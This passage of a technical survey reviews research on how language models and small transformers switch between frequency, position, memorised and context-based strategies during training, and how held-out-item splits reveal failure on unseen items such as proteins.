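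Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, followed language models through training to find out when they answer in this way and when they start to compare sizes. One of their questions is whether France or Brazil is the larger country. The task is content-dependent, since replacing Brazil with Monaco changes the correct answer from the second country to the first. Brazil has about 15 times the area of France, but the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model could choose between them in three ways:

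- By frequency, it names the country it has met more often, which is France.
- By position, it names whichever country the question mentions first (or, in some models, last). If France comes first, the answer is again France.
- By value, it compares the two areas and names Brazil.

Answering by position is a structure-based solution to a content-dependent task. A model that only answered by position would get a perfect score on Işık and Li's renaming test, because its answer is always renamed along with the question, even though it would be wrong half the time.

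### Telling the three strategies apart

Chan and colleagues saved many versions of each model during training, called checkpoints, and fitted a logistic regression to the answers of each one. The regression predicts which country the model will choose, whether or not the choice is correct:

P(first-mentioned) = σ(b + w_f · log(c₁/c₂) + w_v · log(v₁/v₂))

Here c₁ and c₂ are how many times each country's name has occurred in training so far, v₁ and v₂ are the countries' true areas, and σ turns any number into a probability. The constant b represents position, because it favours the first or the second country regardless of which countries are compared.

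The team asked about every pair in both orders to separate the effect of position from that of the other features. Suppose b is 2 and the other two terms together favour France by 1. With France first, the model chooses France with probability σ(2 + 1), or 95%. With Brazil first, the other two terms change sign but b does not, so the model chooses Brazil with probability σ(2 − 1), or 73%. A changed answer therefore indicates a preference for a position, and an unchanged answer indicates a preference for a country.

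A feature's importance is its drop-one accuracy, the percentage points of accuracy that the regression loses without it. If the full regression predicts 90% of a model's choices and a version without frequency predicts 75%, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 15 points. The feature with the highest drop-one accuracy defines the "dominant phase" at that checkpoint.

This measure limits how high frequency and value can score because the two are correlated. Across 215 countries and territories, the correlation between log mentions and log area is 0.62. If both followed a normal distribution, the more frequently mentioned country would be the larger one in about 71% of pairs (1/2 + arcsin(0.62)/π). If a model always named the more frequently mentioned country, the regression could still predict 71% of its choices from area without the frequency feature, so frequency would have a drop-one accuracy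 of only 29. Value has the same ceiling for a model that always answers correctly. Position has a ceiling of 50 because neither of the other features can replace it.

### Changing the training data

For controlled experiments, the team trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens, which each model read twice. Because models of this size don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, the team replaced a small share of the text with statements that had the same wording as the test questions and gave the right answer.

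| Share of task statements | Frequency | Position | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | persists to the end | stays near zero |
| 0.01% | the same | persists to the end | stays near zero |
| 0.1% | the same | short phase | emerges around step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | no phase | emerges within 1,000 steps |

The run took 7,560 steps. The first checkpoint was at step 200, after about 52 million tokens, so the frequency phase may have peaked before then. In the 1% condition, value reached a drop-one accuracy of 18 by the end, which is substantial given a ceiling of about 29.

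A rough count helps explain why the smallest dose had no effect. If each statement has about 20 tokens, the 0.01% condition contains around 5,000 statements, which can cover at most about a fifth of the 23,220 possible pairs. The 1% condition contains about 500,000 statements, an average of more than 20 per pair.

The amount of task data hardly affected the frequency phase, so the team changed how evenly the text mentioned the countries. With 0.1% task statements and natural frequencies throughout, the most common country occurred about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. Evening out both the ordinary text and the statements reduced that ratio to 11. The early frequency phase was strong whenever the ordinary text had natural frequencies, much weaker when only that text was even, and nearly absent when the statements were even too. Use of value was earliest and strongest when both were even,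 and weakest when both had natural frequencies.

Models that compared countries' economic output showed the same pattern. In a third task, models judged which of two people was born more recently, and the frequencies in the task statements mattered more than those in the ordinary text. Chan and colleagues think this may be because these people appear in ordinary text much less often than countries do.

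These experiments manipulate frequency directly, so they are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. However, the team had to select different documents to even out the mentions, which also changed the subject matter. Even late in training, models trained on text with natural frequencies were more accurate when the correct country was the more common one.

### The same sequence in larger models

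The OLMo-2 models learned from natural text without any added task statements, and their training data and checkpoints are public. Chan and colleagues analysed 26 checkpoints for each of four sizes. Frequency appeared briefly at the start in all of them and position followed, but only the two larger models went on to use value:

| Parameters | Best accuracy in the first 20 billion tokens | Final accuracy | Value phase emerges after |
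|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.7% | 60.9% | never |
| 7 billion | 68.0% | 64.7% | never |
| 13 billion | 68.2% | 74.4% | about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32 billion | 61.5% | 84.5% | about 400 billion tokens |

*Accuracy on which of two countries is larger.*

The two smaller models did better near the beginning than at the end, although they never learned the task. In between, the 7-billion model's accuracy fell as low as 45.9%. Its score of 68% alone doesn't show that the model knew anything about the areas of countries, because choosing the more common country would score about 71%, by the estimate above.

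That fall makes the order of the phases puzzling. Chan and colleagues suggest that each strategy is harder to learn than the one before it but eventually reduces the training loss more. This makes sense for the value strategy. But the position strategy is right only half the time on these questions, so a model that switches to it from frequency gets worse at them. Any benefit from the switch must come from other text. They propose checking whether the switch coincides with the model learning to retrieve items from its context, but have not tested this.

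The 32-billion model also answered questions about US states, people, films and universities, covering nine comparisons in two directions each, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, frequency was the dominant feature in 15 of the 18 variants. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more common item is usually the wrong answer. Chan and colleagues conclude that the early phase reflects frequency rather than partial knowledge of the answers. But drop-one accuracy doesn't show whether the model favoured the more common item or the rarer one. A model that chose the rarer item when asked for the smaller one would get the same score, even though it had already learned something about the question.

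A factor can be labelled "dominant" even when its drop-one accuracy is close to zero. When the team retrained the 1-billion model from the beginning to look at its first 1,000 steps, frequency led in seven of nine comparisons at every checkpoint. Its drop-one accuracy at step 200 was 21.3 for the areas of US states but only 0.6 for the release years of films. Value led in the other two comparisons, once with a drop-one accuracy of 0.2. The team attributes value's lead to noise, since the model was still bad at both comparisons at the end of its training. The order of the phases was mostly consistent across the 18 variants, but some variants skipped a phase.

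### New pairs of familiar countries

Most of the controlled experiments trained and tested models on the same pairs of countries, so a model could have stored a separate answer for each pair. It would have had more than enough capacity for the 23,220 bits this requires, although a ranking of all the countries takes only about 1,370 bits.

To test for this, the team trained another small model with 1% task statements but left out a random 20% of the pairs (4,644). On these pairs, the importance of value rose late in training to about the same level as on the trained pairs. The model must therefore have learned something it could apply to new pairs, such as an approximate size or rank for each country.

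The model could learn this because every country appeared in many other training pairs. A country has about 215 possible partners, and on average about 172 of those pairs remained in training. The ordinary text also mentioned every country, the rarest 26 times. The held-out test therefore covers new combinations of familiar items, and none of the experiments tests an unseen item. For a country that never appeared in training, the model would have no rank to use. A preference for the familiar country might still give the right answer fairly often, because rarely mentioned countries tend to be small. The study doesn't test whether a model would show that preference when one of the embeddings is untrained.

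### Finished models that hold the facts

A model can also follow a shortcut even when it has the information it needs. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, including river lengths and building heights. They asked each model which of two items was larger or smaller, and separately asked for each item's number. Ranking the items by the model's own numbers gave consistently and substantially more correct answers than the model's direct choices. The smallest models were barely better than chance when they chose directly.

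Part of the gap may come from the scoring. When a reply contained several numbers, the team used the one closest to the truth, which makes the models' numerical knowledge look somewhat better than it is. But this can't easily explain why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but made worse direct choices.

Lehmann and colleagues tested three surface cues as possible causes: the popularity of an item, the order of mention, and how closely its name is associated with words like "longest". In real data these cues often coincide with each other and with the correct answer, so the team selected a subset of comparisons in which each cue favoured the correct answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then divided the accuracy when a cue favoured the correct answer by the accuracy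 when it didn't. For example, accuracies of 60% and 50% would give a ratio of 1.2.

Order had the largest effect of the three cues, with a ratio of almost 2 for the smallest Qwen3 model. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with size, to around 1.5 in the largest models. So popularity still influences finished models of every size, but it is not the main reason for their errors.

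The larger models were also better at using their numbers when these were far enough apart to be reliable. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the two numbers were about 0.8 standard deviations further apart when the model followed them than when it followed the surface cues. In the 1-billion-parameter models, there was almost no difference. Letting Qwen3 models reason in writing before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, but they still sometimes produced an answer first and then numbers to support it.

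Whether popularity helps depends on the subject. The more popular of two countries had the larger population in 68% of the pairs, but the more popular of two chemical elements had the higher atomic number in only 24%, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are more familiar. Comparing elements is a better test of knowledge than comparing countries, since a model that relies on popularity will get most of the element pairs wrong.

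Lehmann and colleagues measured popularity by page views, which are only a proxy for corpus frequency. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two newer OLMo models. They asked the models which of two items was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking. The ranking's correlation with the number of mentions was 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter one. These figures are high partly because the sample contained only the most and least frequent items of each type. Among the least frequent items alone, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.31, compared with 0.10 for page views. Finished models' popularity judgments therefore roughly reflect how common an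 item was in training, but they are not precise for rare items.

Popular wrong options can also make stronger models less accurate. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) kept the question and correct answer of multiple-choice items fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 67.3% of the time when the correct answer was the most popular option and 58.7% when it was the least popular. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. The effect is less clear in the small open models that make up most of the study. Llama-3-8B, for example, went from 44.9% to 45.5%. When the correct answer was the least popular option, every wrong option was more popular by design. The paper's finding that 99.8% of errors in that condition went to a more popular option therefore doesn't show why the models chose those options.

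### A rule coloured by frequency

In 2021, before these studies, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* examined how frequency and rules combine in English verb agreement, where "the dog" takes "runs" and "the dogs" takes "run". The rule is a comparison, since the subject and the verb must have the same grammatical number, but applying it requires knowing whether each word belongs to the singular or the plural class.

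The team trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so that they knew how often each word and each subject–verb pair had occurred. They tested it on natural sentences and on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but make no sense, such as one about a sheepdog that reviews a damaging effect. Natural sentences often contain other clues to the right verb form, but in the nonce sentences the subject was the only one. The error rates can be compared with those of two simple methods that have no rule:

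| Error rate | Natural, seen pairs | Natural, unseen pairs | Nonce, seen pairs | Nonce, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39.1% | 39.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Choose the more common subject–verb pair | 22.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| BERT | 3.3% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A model that only memorized pairs would have to guess on unseen ones, so its error rate on them would be 50%. BERT's error rate rose by only 5.5 points on unseen pairs in natural sentences and 2 points in nonce ones, so it wasn't just recalling pairs.

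Word frequency nevertheless had a large effect. On nonce sentences, BERT was wrong 2.2% of the time when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the other form, and 62.5% of the time when the other form was at least 16 times as common. "Combat", for instance, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

The team tested whether frequency caused the errors by removing 60 verbs from the training text, putting them back at chosen frequencies and training new models. When both forms of a verb were equally common, errors fell as the verb became more frequent. When the frequency of the correct form stayed the same, errors rose as the other form became more common.

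These two effects seem to have different causes. The team trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical number from BERT's internal vectors. For rare verbs, the probes often failed to tell whether the form was singular or plural, and the combined error rate of the subject and verb probes was close to BERT's own. One would expect this if BERT applied the rule correctly but had not learned which forms were singular. BERT seemed to need between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn this.

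When the other form was much more common, however, BERT chose it, even though the probes could read the number of the correct form as well as before. The information was available, but frequency outweighed it, as in the models that hold the right numbers but follow a shortcut. The experiments don't establish whether BERT had a rule for these verbs that frequency overrode, or had no rule for them.

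Evening out frequencies does not always help. In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) trained small transformers on sentences in which the nouns were all singular or all plural, as in "the singers by the dancers sing". Such sentences don't show whether the verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The models learned agreement with the subject best when each verb had one especially common subject, making up about 40% of its subjects, but also occurred with many others. With completely even pairings, nothing linked a verb to its subject more than to any other noun, and with very predictable pairings the models failed to generalise. The country experiments, where uneven frequencies slowed learning, varied how often single items occurred, whereas this study varied how often particular words occurred together.

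The BERT results don't show whether a model can apply the agreement rule to a new word. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, added two made-up nouns, a singular and its plural, to Qwen3-VL models, which accept both images and text. They trained only the two new embeddings, with 15 examples for each noun. In one version, the captions were identical for both nouns, and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several. The models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three nouns of the opposite number between the new noun and the verb, though less often than for real nouns. During training, the new embeddings had moved towards those of familiar singular or plural nouns. The models could therefore apply the existing rule to a new word, but only after the word's embedding had come to encode its grammatical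 number.

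## When memory of items replaces the use of context

A network can often find the same answer in two places, its input and its memory. Suppose every prompt pairs a few names with numbers, as in "dax 7, wug 3", and the network has to give the number for "dax". If "dax" goes with 7 in every training prompt, the network can either copy the 7 from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Copying is structure-based, because it would work with any names and numbers, while recall is content-dependent. Both give the right answer on all the training data, so a low training loss doesn't show which one the network learned. Testing the network on a prompt that pairs "dax" with 3 does show this, because it will answer 3 if it copies and 7 if it recalls.

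### Data that favour context or memory

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied the choice between memory and context with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. The model saw eight drawings, each followed by its label, and had to predict the label of a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" inputs, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could look up its label. In the other inputs, the characters were random, so the model usually had to recall the label from training.

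The test of in-context learning used characters the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random in each input. The test of in-weights learning used familiar characters that weren't among the first eight in the input. In-context learning grew stronger with burstier inputs, more characters, several possible labels per character and more variation between drawings of the same character. Most of these changes also weakened in-weights learning. For example, with 12,800 characters (made by rotating and flipping the originals) instead of 1,600, each character appears only an eighth as often, so the model has less chance to memorise its label.

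When all characters were equally common, no model did well on both tests. The team then made the frequency of the character at rank r proportional to 1/r^α (a Zipf distribution). Strong skew eliminated in-context learning. But with α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the model could recall the labels of the ten most common characters and use the context for new ones. By a quick calculation, those ten make up about 29% of all draws from 12,800 characters, while a character in the middle of the ranking comes up about once in 64,000 draws. The model never memorised the labels of the rarer characters, whatever the skew.

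Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned to use the context. Attention may be nearly sufficient, because *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reports the same effects of the data in a minimal network with little besides attention.

The new characters in these tests were unseen, but an image network trained along with the transformer computed their vectors from strokes they share with familiar characters. A new name in an embedding table, by contrast, has an untrained vector. The models also never had to produce a new label.

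### In-context learning that fades

In the 2022 experiments, in-context learning sometimes declined late in training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained similar models for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. Every input was bursty, so the model could always answer correctly by looking up the label in its context. In-context learning still rose and then faded, while in-weights learning slowly increased and the training loss kept falling.

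More characters, moderate skew and wider embeddings all slowed this decline, but making the model deeper had no consistent effect. A penalty on squared weights (L2 regularisation) appeared to stop it, at least for as long as the team trained, although in-weights learning then faded instead. The penalty helped when applied to the feed-forward layers or the image network, but not when applied only to attention. This fits the team's hypothesis that stored labels compete with the context mechanism for room in the model.

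They also suggested why models might eventually rely on memory instead of context. Attention always puts a little weight on the wrong drawings, so a looked-up label is never quite certain, and a well-memorised one can eventually have a lower loss. They did not test this idea or train any large language models.

### Why it fades

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Each input had two labelled drawings of characters and a third to label. To their surprise, the trained network still used the context to narrow the options to two labels, then used its memory to choose between them. Suppose the third character had the label 24 in training. If 24 appeared anywhere in the input, even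 next to a different character, the network chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. If 24 was missing, the network did barely better than chance.

The mechanism explains how one solution can turn into the other. While the network still used the context fully, first-layer heads passed information from each drawing to the label after it, and second-layer heads attended to the label whose drawing matched the new one. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions instead, so the label positions no longer carried information about the drawings before them. The second-layer heads then attended to the label that the new drawing's character had in training. The second layer hardly changed. When the team put that layer's final weights into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved as they had before, except at the very start of training.

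Because the two solutions share a layer, learning one can help a network learn the other. When the labels were reshuffled for every input, making memory useless, networks trained from scratch learned very slowly. They learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up using memory.

The team could also make in-context learning last by including in the input the exact drawing that the network had to label, rather than another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. This supports the idea that memory eventually gains an advantage because matching is imperfect. The result also matters for text, where a repeated token is an exact copy.

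Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the timing by a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. In one of their three tasks, someone draws balls from one of D urns, and the model predicts the colour of the next ball. It can do this in two ways:

- It can count. With m possible colours, the probability of a colour seen k times in n draws is (k + 1)/(n + m). After three red balls in four draws, with eight possible colours, this gives 1/3 for red.
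- It can remember the contents of all D urns, work out which urn the balls probably came from, and predict from that.

Counting works for any urn, but remembering the D training urns gives better predictions on them. Remembering is also more complex, since the model must store every training urn. In the theory, remembering's lower loss matters more as training goes on, while the penalty for its complexity stays the same, so a model that starts by counting may later switch to remembering. With three adjustable parameters and no access to the weights, the theory predicted the outputs of transformers throughout training almost perfectly. It also correctly implies that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with D.

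This theory describes when switching to memory is worthwhile, and the account based on shared layers describes how a particular network makes the switch, so the two are compatible. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews two further explanations. In the first, a network learns to use context faster than it memorises, but regularisation later weakens the context mechanism. In the second, context is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of them. All these explanations require items to recur often enough, with the same answers, for memory to catch up with context.

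Much of the text a language model processes doesn't recur in this way. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) notes that the number of possible word sequences grows exponentially with their length, so a model can't store statistics for all the long ones. It could plausibly store statistics for short sequences and use the context to decide how to weight them. This is a theoretical reason to expect in-context learning to survive in large models rather than a measured result.

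Fine-tuning experiments give some direct evidence that the outcome depends on the data. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned models for several language pairs with examples in the prompt. After training with examples that resembled the target, in-context learning stayed about the same or improved, but the models also copied from the examples more than they did after training with random ones.

### Replacing an embedding with a random vector

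A model may keep using context for familiar words but lose the ability to use it for new ones. Anand and colleagues call the ability to use context for familiar words conditional in-context learning. A model has structural in-context learning only if it still succeeds when a random vector replaces the embedding of at least one item. This replacement removes everything training stored in the embedding, so the model has to rely on the rest of the input.

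Their first experiment used the MultiBERTs, copies of BERT with public checkpoints from throughout training. For each layer of each checkpoint, the team trained a probe to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary text, and then applied it to simple sentences. The sentences separate a strategy based on the word from one based on its place in the sentence:

| Test words | Example | Result if the model relies on the word | Result if the model relies on its place |
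|---|---|---|---|
| Head (most frequent 1,500 nouns and 1,500 adjectives) | the dog is happy | right | right |
| Tail (least frequent 1,500 of each) | the same, with rare words | right if it has learned the word | right |
| Switched | the happy is dog | "dog" is the noun | "happy" is the noun |
| Random vectors | the ___ is ___ | chance | right |

The early success on random vectors was greatest in the middle layers and had fallen to chance by the end of training. On the switched sentences, the probe's answers increasingly followed the word rather than its place. For real words in their normal places, the seventh layer at first gave much better results than the embeddings alone, but this advantage nearly disappeared, sooner for frequent words than for rare ones. The shrinking advantage shows that the embeddings had caught up, which could happen even if the later layers still used context.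 The switched sentences are better evidence that those layers had stopped using it.

The probes may have fallen to chance on random vectors for another reason. The team trained each probe on real words, so late in the model's training a probe could do well by relying on what the embeddings contributed. It might then fail on a random vector even if the model still represented the word's place in some other form.

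A second experiment, with the language model Pythia-1.4B, avoids this problem because it needs no probe. The model had to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and the team compared the probabilities it gave to Z and Y. When X, Y and Z were letters of the alphabet, accuracy rose during training until it was almost perfect. When an unseen token replaced X, accuracy rose early and then fell below 50%. So on this task, a model trained on ordinary text kept its conditional in-context learning while its structural in-context learning declined.

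A model that was guessing would score about 50%, though, so a score below that means the model preferred Y. It may have copied the word that followed X in the first premise. To do that, it would have had to recognise the unseen token when it appeared again, so the result doesn't show that the model couldn't use the token at all.

The two abilities also separated when Anand and colleagues adapted the Omniglot experiment to tokens with learned embeddings. In-context learning persisted for familiar tokens but disappeared abruptly for random vectors. Its persistence for familiar tokens fits the finding that exact matches make in-context learning last, since two copies of a token have the same embedding. Its disappearance for random vectors shows that exact matches aren't enough to preserve it for new items.

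### A task that memory almost solves

The team then built an artificial language to control how common and how ambiguous words were. Each input has a noun, an adjective and the word "is", in the order "dog is happy" or "is happy dog", and then repeats the noun or the adjective as a query. If the query is the noun, the model must answer "happy dog dog", and if it is the adjective, "happy happy happy". The answer always consists of words from the input, so the model always needs the context, and memory can only help it decide whether the query is a noun or an adjective.

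There are 10,000 words, and 10% of them can be either a noun or an adjective. The context always settles the matter, because the word right after "is" is the adjective. A model that relies on its memory of the query word is right about the 90% of words that have a fixed class but has to guess on the other 10%. It gets half of those right, which makes 95% in all, or 1 − ε/2 for a share ε of ambiguous words. (If it also recalled the class of the other word, it could work out the answer by elimination unless both were ambiguous, which would raise the limit to about 99.5%.)

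The remaining errors create training pressure to use context. When training included no ambiguous words, the model did not learn a context strategy. For a fair comparison, the team tested only unambiguous words, on which both strategies can score 100%.

Structural in-context learning again appeared early and then vanished, whether word frequencies were uniform or followed a Zipf distribution. It vanished when a word's class started to become predictable from its embedding. By the end of training, the noun and adjective embeddings formed separate clusters, both far from where random vectors lie. The later layers then received almost only vectors from these clusters, which may be why they could no longer handle vectors from elsewhere. The test also required the model to output the new word, which was possible because the model used the same vector for a word's input and output. A failure could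 come from either processing the new word or outputting it.

With moderate skew, the model tended to use memory for common words and context for rare ones. With strong skew (α = 1.5), it memorised the common words and failed on the rare ones. Training hardly changes a rare word's embedding, so the word poses nearly the same problem as a random vector. This failure barely lowers the model's average accuracy. If all 10,000 words follow a single ranking with α = 1.5, the rarest 1,000 account for only about 0.04% of occurrences. Reducing the vocabulary to 1,000 words removed the failure, presumably because the model then saw even the rare words often enough.

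L2 regularisation, which had preserved conditional in-context learning in the Omniglot experiments, didn't preserve structural in-context learning. Performance on rare words and random vectors was still poor.

### Resetting the embeddings

Active forgetting replaces all the embeddings with new random ones every k steps, without resetting the other weights. Chen and colleagues had developed it to make it easier to add languages to a model. After each reset, every word is in effect an unseen item, so what the later layers have learned is useful only if it works with arbitrary vectors. Anand and colleagues used k = 1,000 in the artificial language. Accuracy on random vectors became almost perfect at every level of skew they tested, including for vectors that had not occurred in training.

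Resetting the embeddings keeps them from accumulating any knowledge. A probe never separated nouns from adjectives using their embeddings alone. This is harmless when the context always contains the answer, but it would be a serious problem in a language model that has to store what words mean. Accuracy also dropped after each reset, most of all with skewed data. With α = 1.5, the model took nearly 60,000 steps, or about 60 resets, to rely on context more than memory for common words.

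Temporary forgetting also resets the embeddings, but only during the first N steps, and then lets them train normally. The model first learns a procedure that works with any vectors, then memorises the common words. A plausible reason the procedure survives is that it already solves the task when the resets stop, so little error remains to change it. In ordinary training, the procedure is still incomplete when the embeddings start to encode the answer.

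| Training, with strong skew | Strategy for common words | Rare words | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | memory | near-zero accuracy | fails |
| Active forgetting | context | near-perfect accuracy | near-perfect accuracy |
| Temporary forgetting | memory | near-perfect accuracy | near-perfect accuracy |

Temporary forgetting needs careful timing. If N is too small, the model only sometimes keeps its ability to handle new items, and if N is very large, the model behaves as it does under active forgetting. For the artificial language, the team searched many combinations of k and N for the best ones. They did less tuning for the token version of the Omniglot task, where temporary forgetting retained about 90% of the in-weights learning for common tokens.

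Retraining a large model from scratch would be expensive, so the team also tried a version for models that were already trained. They fine-tuned GPT-2 large on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, replacing about 10% of the tokens with random vectors at each step, and afterwards restored the original embeddings. On the X, Y, Z syllogism with an unseen X, accuracy rose from 2% to 92.7%. With ordinary letters, it fell only from 93.3% to 92.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with unseen tokens well below chance.

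This is a large change from a short intervention, but the experiment tested only one sentence template and one model from 2019. Only X was new, so the model never had to output an unseen token, which the artificial language does require. The correct answer was also always the last letter mentioned before "Therefore", so a model that had merely come to prefer the most recent letter would score just as well without connecting X to Y and Y to Z. Adding an irrelevant premise at the end would help to distinguish this preference from actual use of the premises. Anand and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave open whether temporary forgetting would work in large-scale pretraining.

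### Broad categories before narrow ones

A network can also generalise early and become more specific later when the answer depends entirely on word categories. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained 100 tiny transformers, each with one layer and four-dimensional embeddings, on an artificial language. Each sentence has one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order, with an irrelevant word before or after them. Each category has 40 words. The Q words are divided into two groups of 20, and each group of 20 is divided into two groups of ten. The P word determines which group of ten the Q word can come from.

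The models first learned that a Q word comes last, then which 20 Q words were possible, and finally which ten. In one model whose embeddings the team tracked during training, the three levels of category became visible by steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000. At step 15,000, the 40 words that one model ranked highest after a certain beginning were exactly the Q words, but the four groups of ten were mixed together, so some words that never followed such a beginning in training ranked above words that did. The models learned in the same order when the team rearranged the first three categories.

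A rough calculation helps explain this order. The language has 170 words, so knowing that a Q word comes next reduces the uncertainty by about 2.1 bits, and each later halving of the options reduces it by only one more bit. The broad categories also help predict the other words in the sentence, but the groups of ten help predict only the last one.

The models learned which combinations of categories were allowed. The test sentences were new, so the models hadn't narrowed their predictions to individual sentences from the training data. Narrowing was an improvement here because the early generalisation was wrong, whereas in the experiments with random vectors the early strategy was right and the model lost it. Wang and colleagues trained the models on every word in the language, so their results don't apply directly to unseen items.

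Learning broad categories first is compatible with the finding by Chan, Huang and colleagues that language models compare countries by corpus frequency before they use position or value. Models can't use word frequency in the artificial language, since each of the 160 category words occurs in exactly 8,000 of the 320,000 possible sentences. Wang and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all the words in a category, whereas the country experiments had the model choose between two members of the same category. A model that knew only that a country name comes next, and how common each name is, would give nearly all the probability to country names and rank France above Brazil. It would appear to have learned the category when the probabilities were added up, and to be relying on frequency when it had to choose between two countries.

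Repeating the experiment with uneven word frequencies would test whether the two findings fit together in this way. If they do, the Q words should still rise to the top first, but common ones should come ahead of rare ones, whichever group of ten they belong to.

In the results on random vectors, the models used a word's place first and its identity later, which also seems to conflict with the country experiments. However, a model can use a word's place to tell whether it is a noun, but the order in which a question mentions two countries is no guide to their size. Corpus frequency is also easier to learn than part of speech, because a model can store it as a single number that makes a word more or less likely everywhere. The MultiBERT experiment didn't measure frequency preferences, so it could have missed a brief frequency phase, like the one in the country experiments, before the models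 learned to use a word's place.

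## Predicting and measuring failure on unseen proteins, names and products

A model that has only memorised its items can still get an excellent test score, because the score depends on how many of the questions concern items it has never met. Let u be the share of test questions about unseen items, a the model's accuracy on known items and b its accuracy on unseen ones. Then

accuracy = (1 − u)·a + u·b

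For the hidden set S, where a coin flip decides whether each name is a member, a perfect memoriser has a = 1 and b = 0.5:

| Share of questions about unseen names (u) | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·1 + 0·0.5 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8·1 + 0.2·0.5 | 90% |
| 1 | 0·1 + 1·0.5 | 50% |

A model that is right nine times in ten on both known and unseen names would also score 90%. If every name in actual use were new, that model would still score 90%, while the memoriser would drop to 50%. To distinguish the two, a tester has to measure a and b separately.

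### Why a random split hides the failure

The usual way to test a model is to set aside a random 20% of the examples and train on the rest. This keeps the test examples out of training, but the items in them can still appear there. If an item occurs in k examples and one of these is in the test set, the item is unseen only if the other k − 1 are in the test set too. This has probability 0.2^(k−1), which is 20% for an item with two examples, 0.16% for one with five and about one in two million for one with ten. When most items recur, u is close to zero and the score is close to a.

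A held-out-item split sets u deliberately. The tester first chooses which items to hold out, then removes every example that contains any of them from the training data. If all the test questions concern held-out items, the score is b. Three other tests help to explain a low b:

| Test | What the tester does | What the result reveals | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming items | swaps items in the test input for others and adjusts the correct answer | a drop means that the model relies on particular items | failure on unseen items, if all the replacements are familiar |
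| Reordering items | moves items without changing the correct answer | a drop means that the model relies on position | memorised items, which the model recognises wherever they stand |
| Removing features | replaces each item's description with a random one and retrains the model | an unchanged score means that the model didn't need the description | whether a model forced to use the description could learn from it |
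| Held-out-item split | keeps chosen items out of training altogether | the gap between a and b | the cause of the gap, and any close relatives of the test items in training |

Removing features is the only one of these tests in which a steady score is a bad sign. For a model that is already trained, replacing an item's embedding with a random vector can substitute for a held-out-item split without retraining.

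### Three classes of protein pair

Protein researchers have used these tests more than researchers in most other fields. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Many proteins work by binding to other proteins. Laboratories can't test every pair, so researchers train models to predict from two sequences whether the proteins interact. The task is content-dependent because replacing one protein with another can change the answer. But the sequence should contain at least some of the relevant information, so an ideal model could do well on proteins that weren't in its training data.

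Published models that predict protein–protein interactions from sequences often report accuracies of 95% to 99%. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) call such figures dubious because binding depends on three-dimensional shape, which is very hard to predict from a sequence. They found 32 methods in the literature, only 12 of which had public source code.

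Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, had already identified a likely reason for the high scores. A question about a pair contains two items, so they divided test pairs into three classes:

- C1: both proteins occur in training pairs, though not with each other.
- C2: only one of the two proteins occurs in training.
- C3: neither protein occurs in training.

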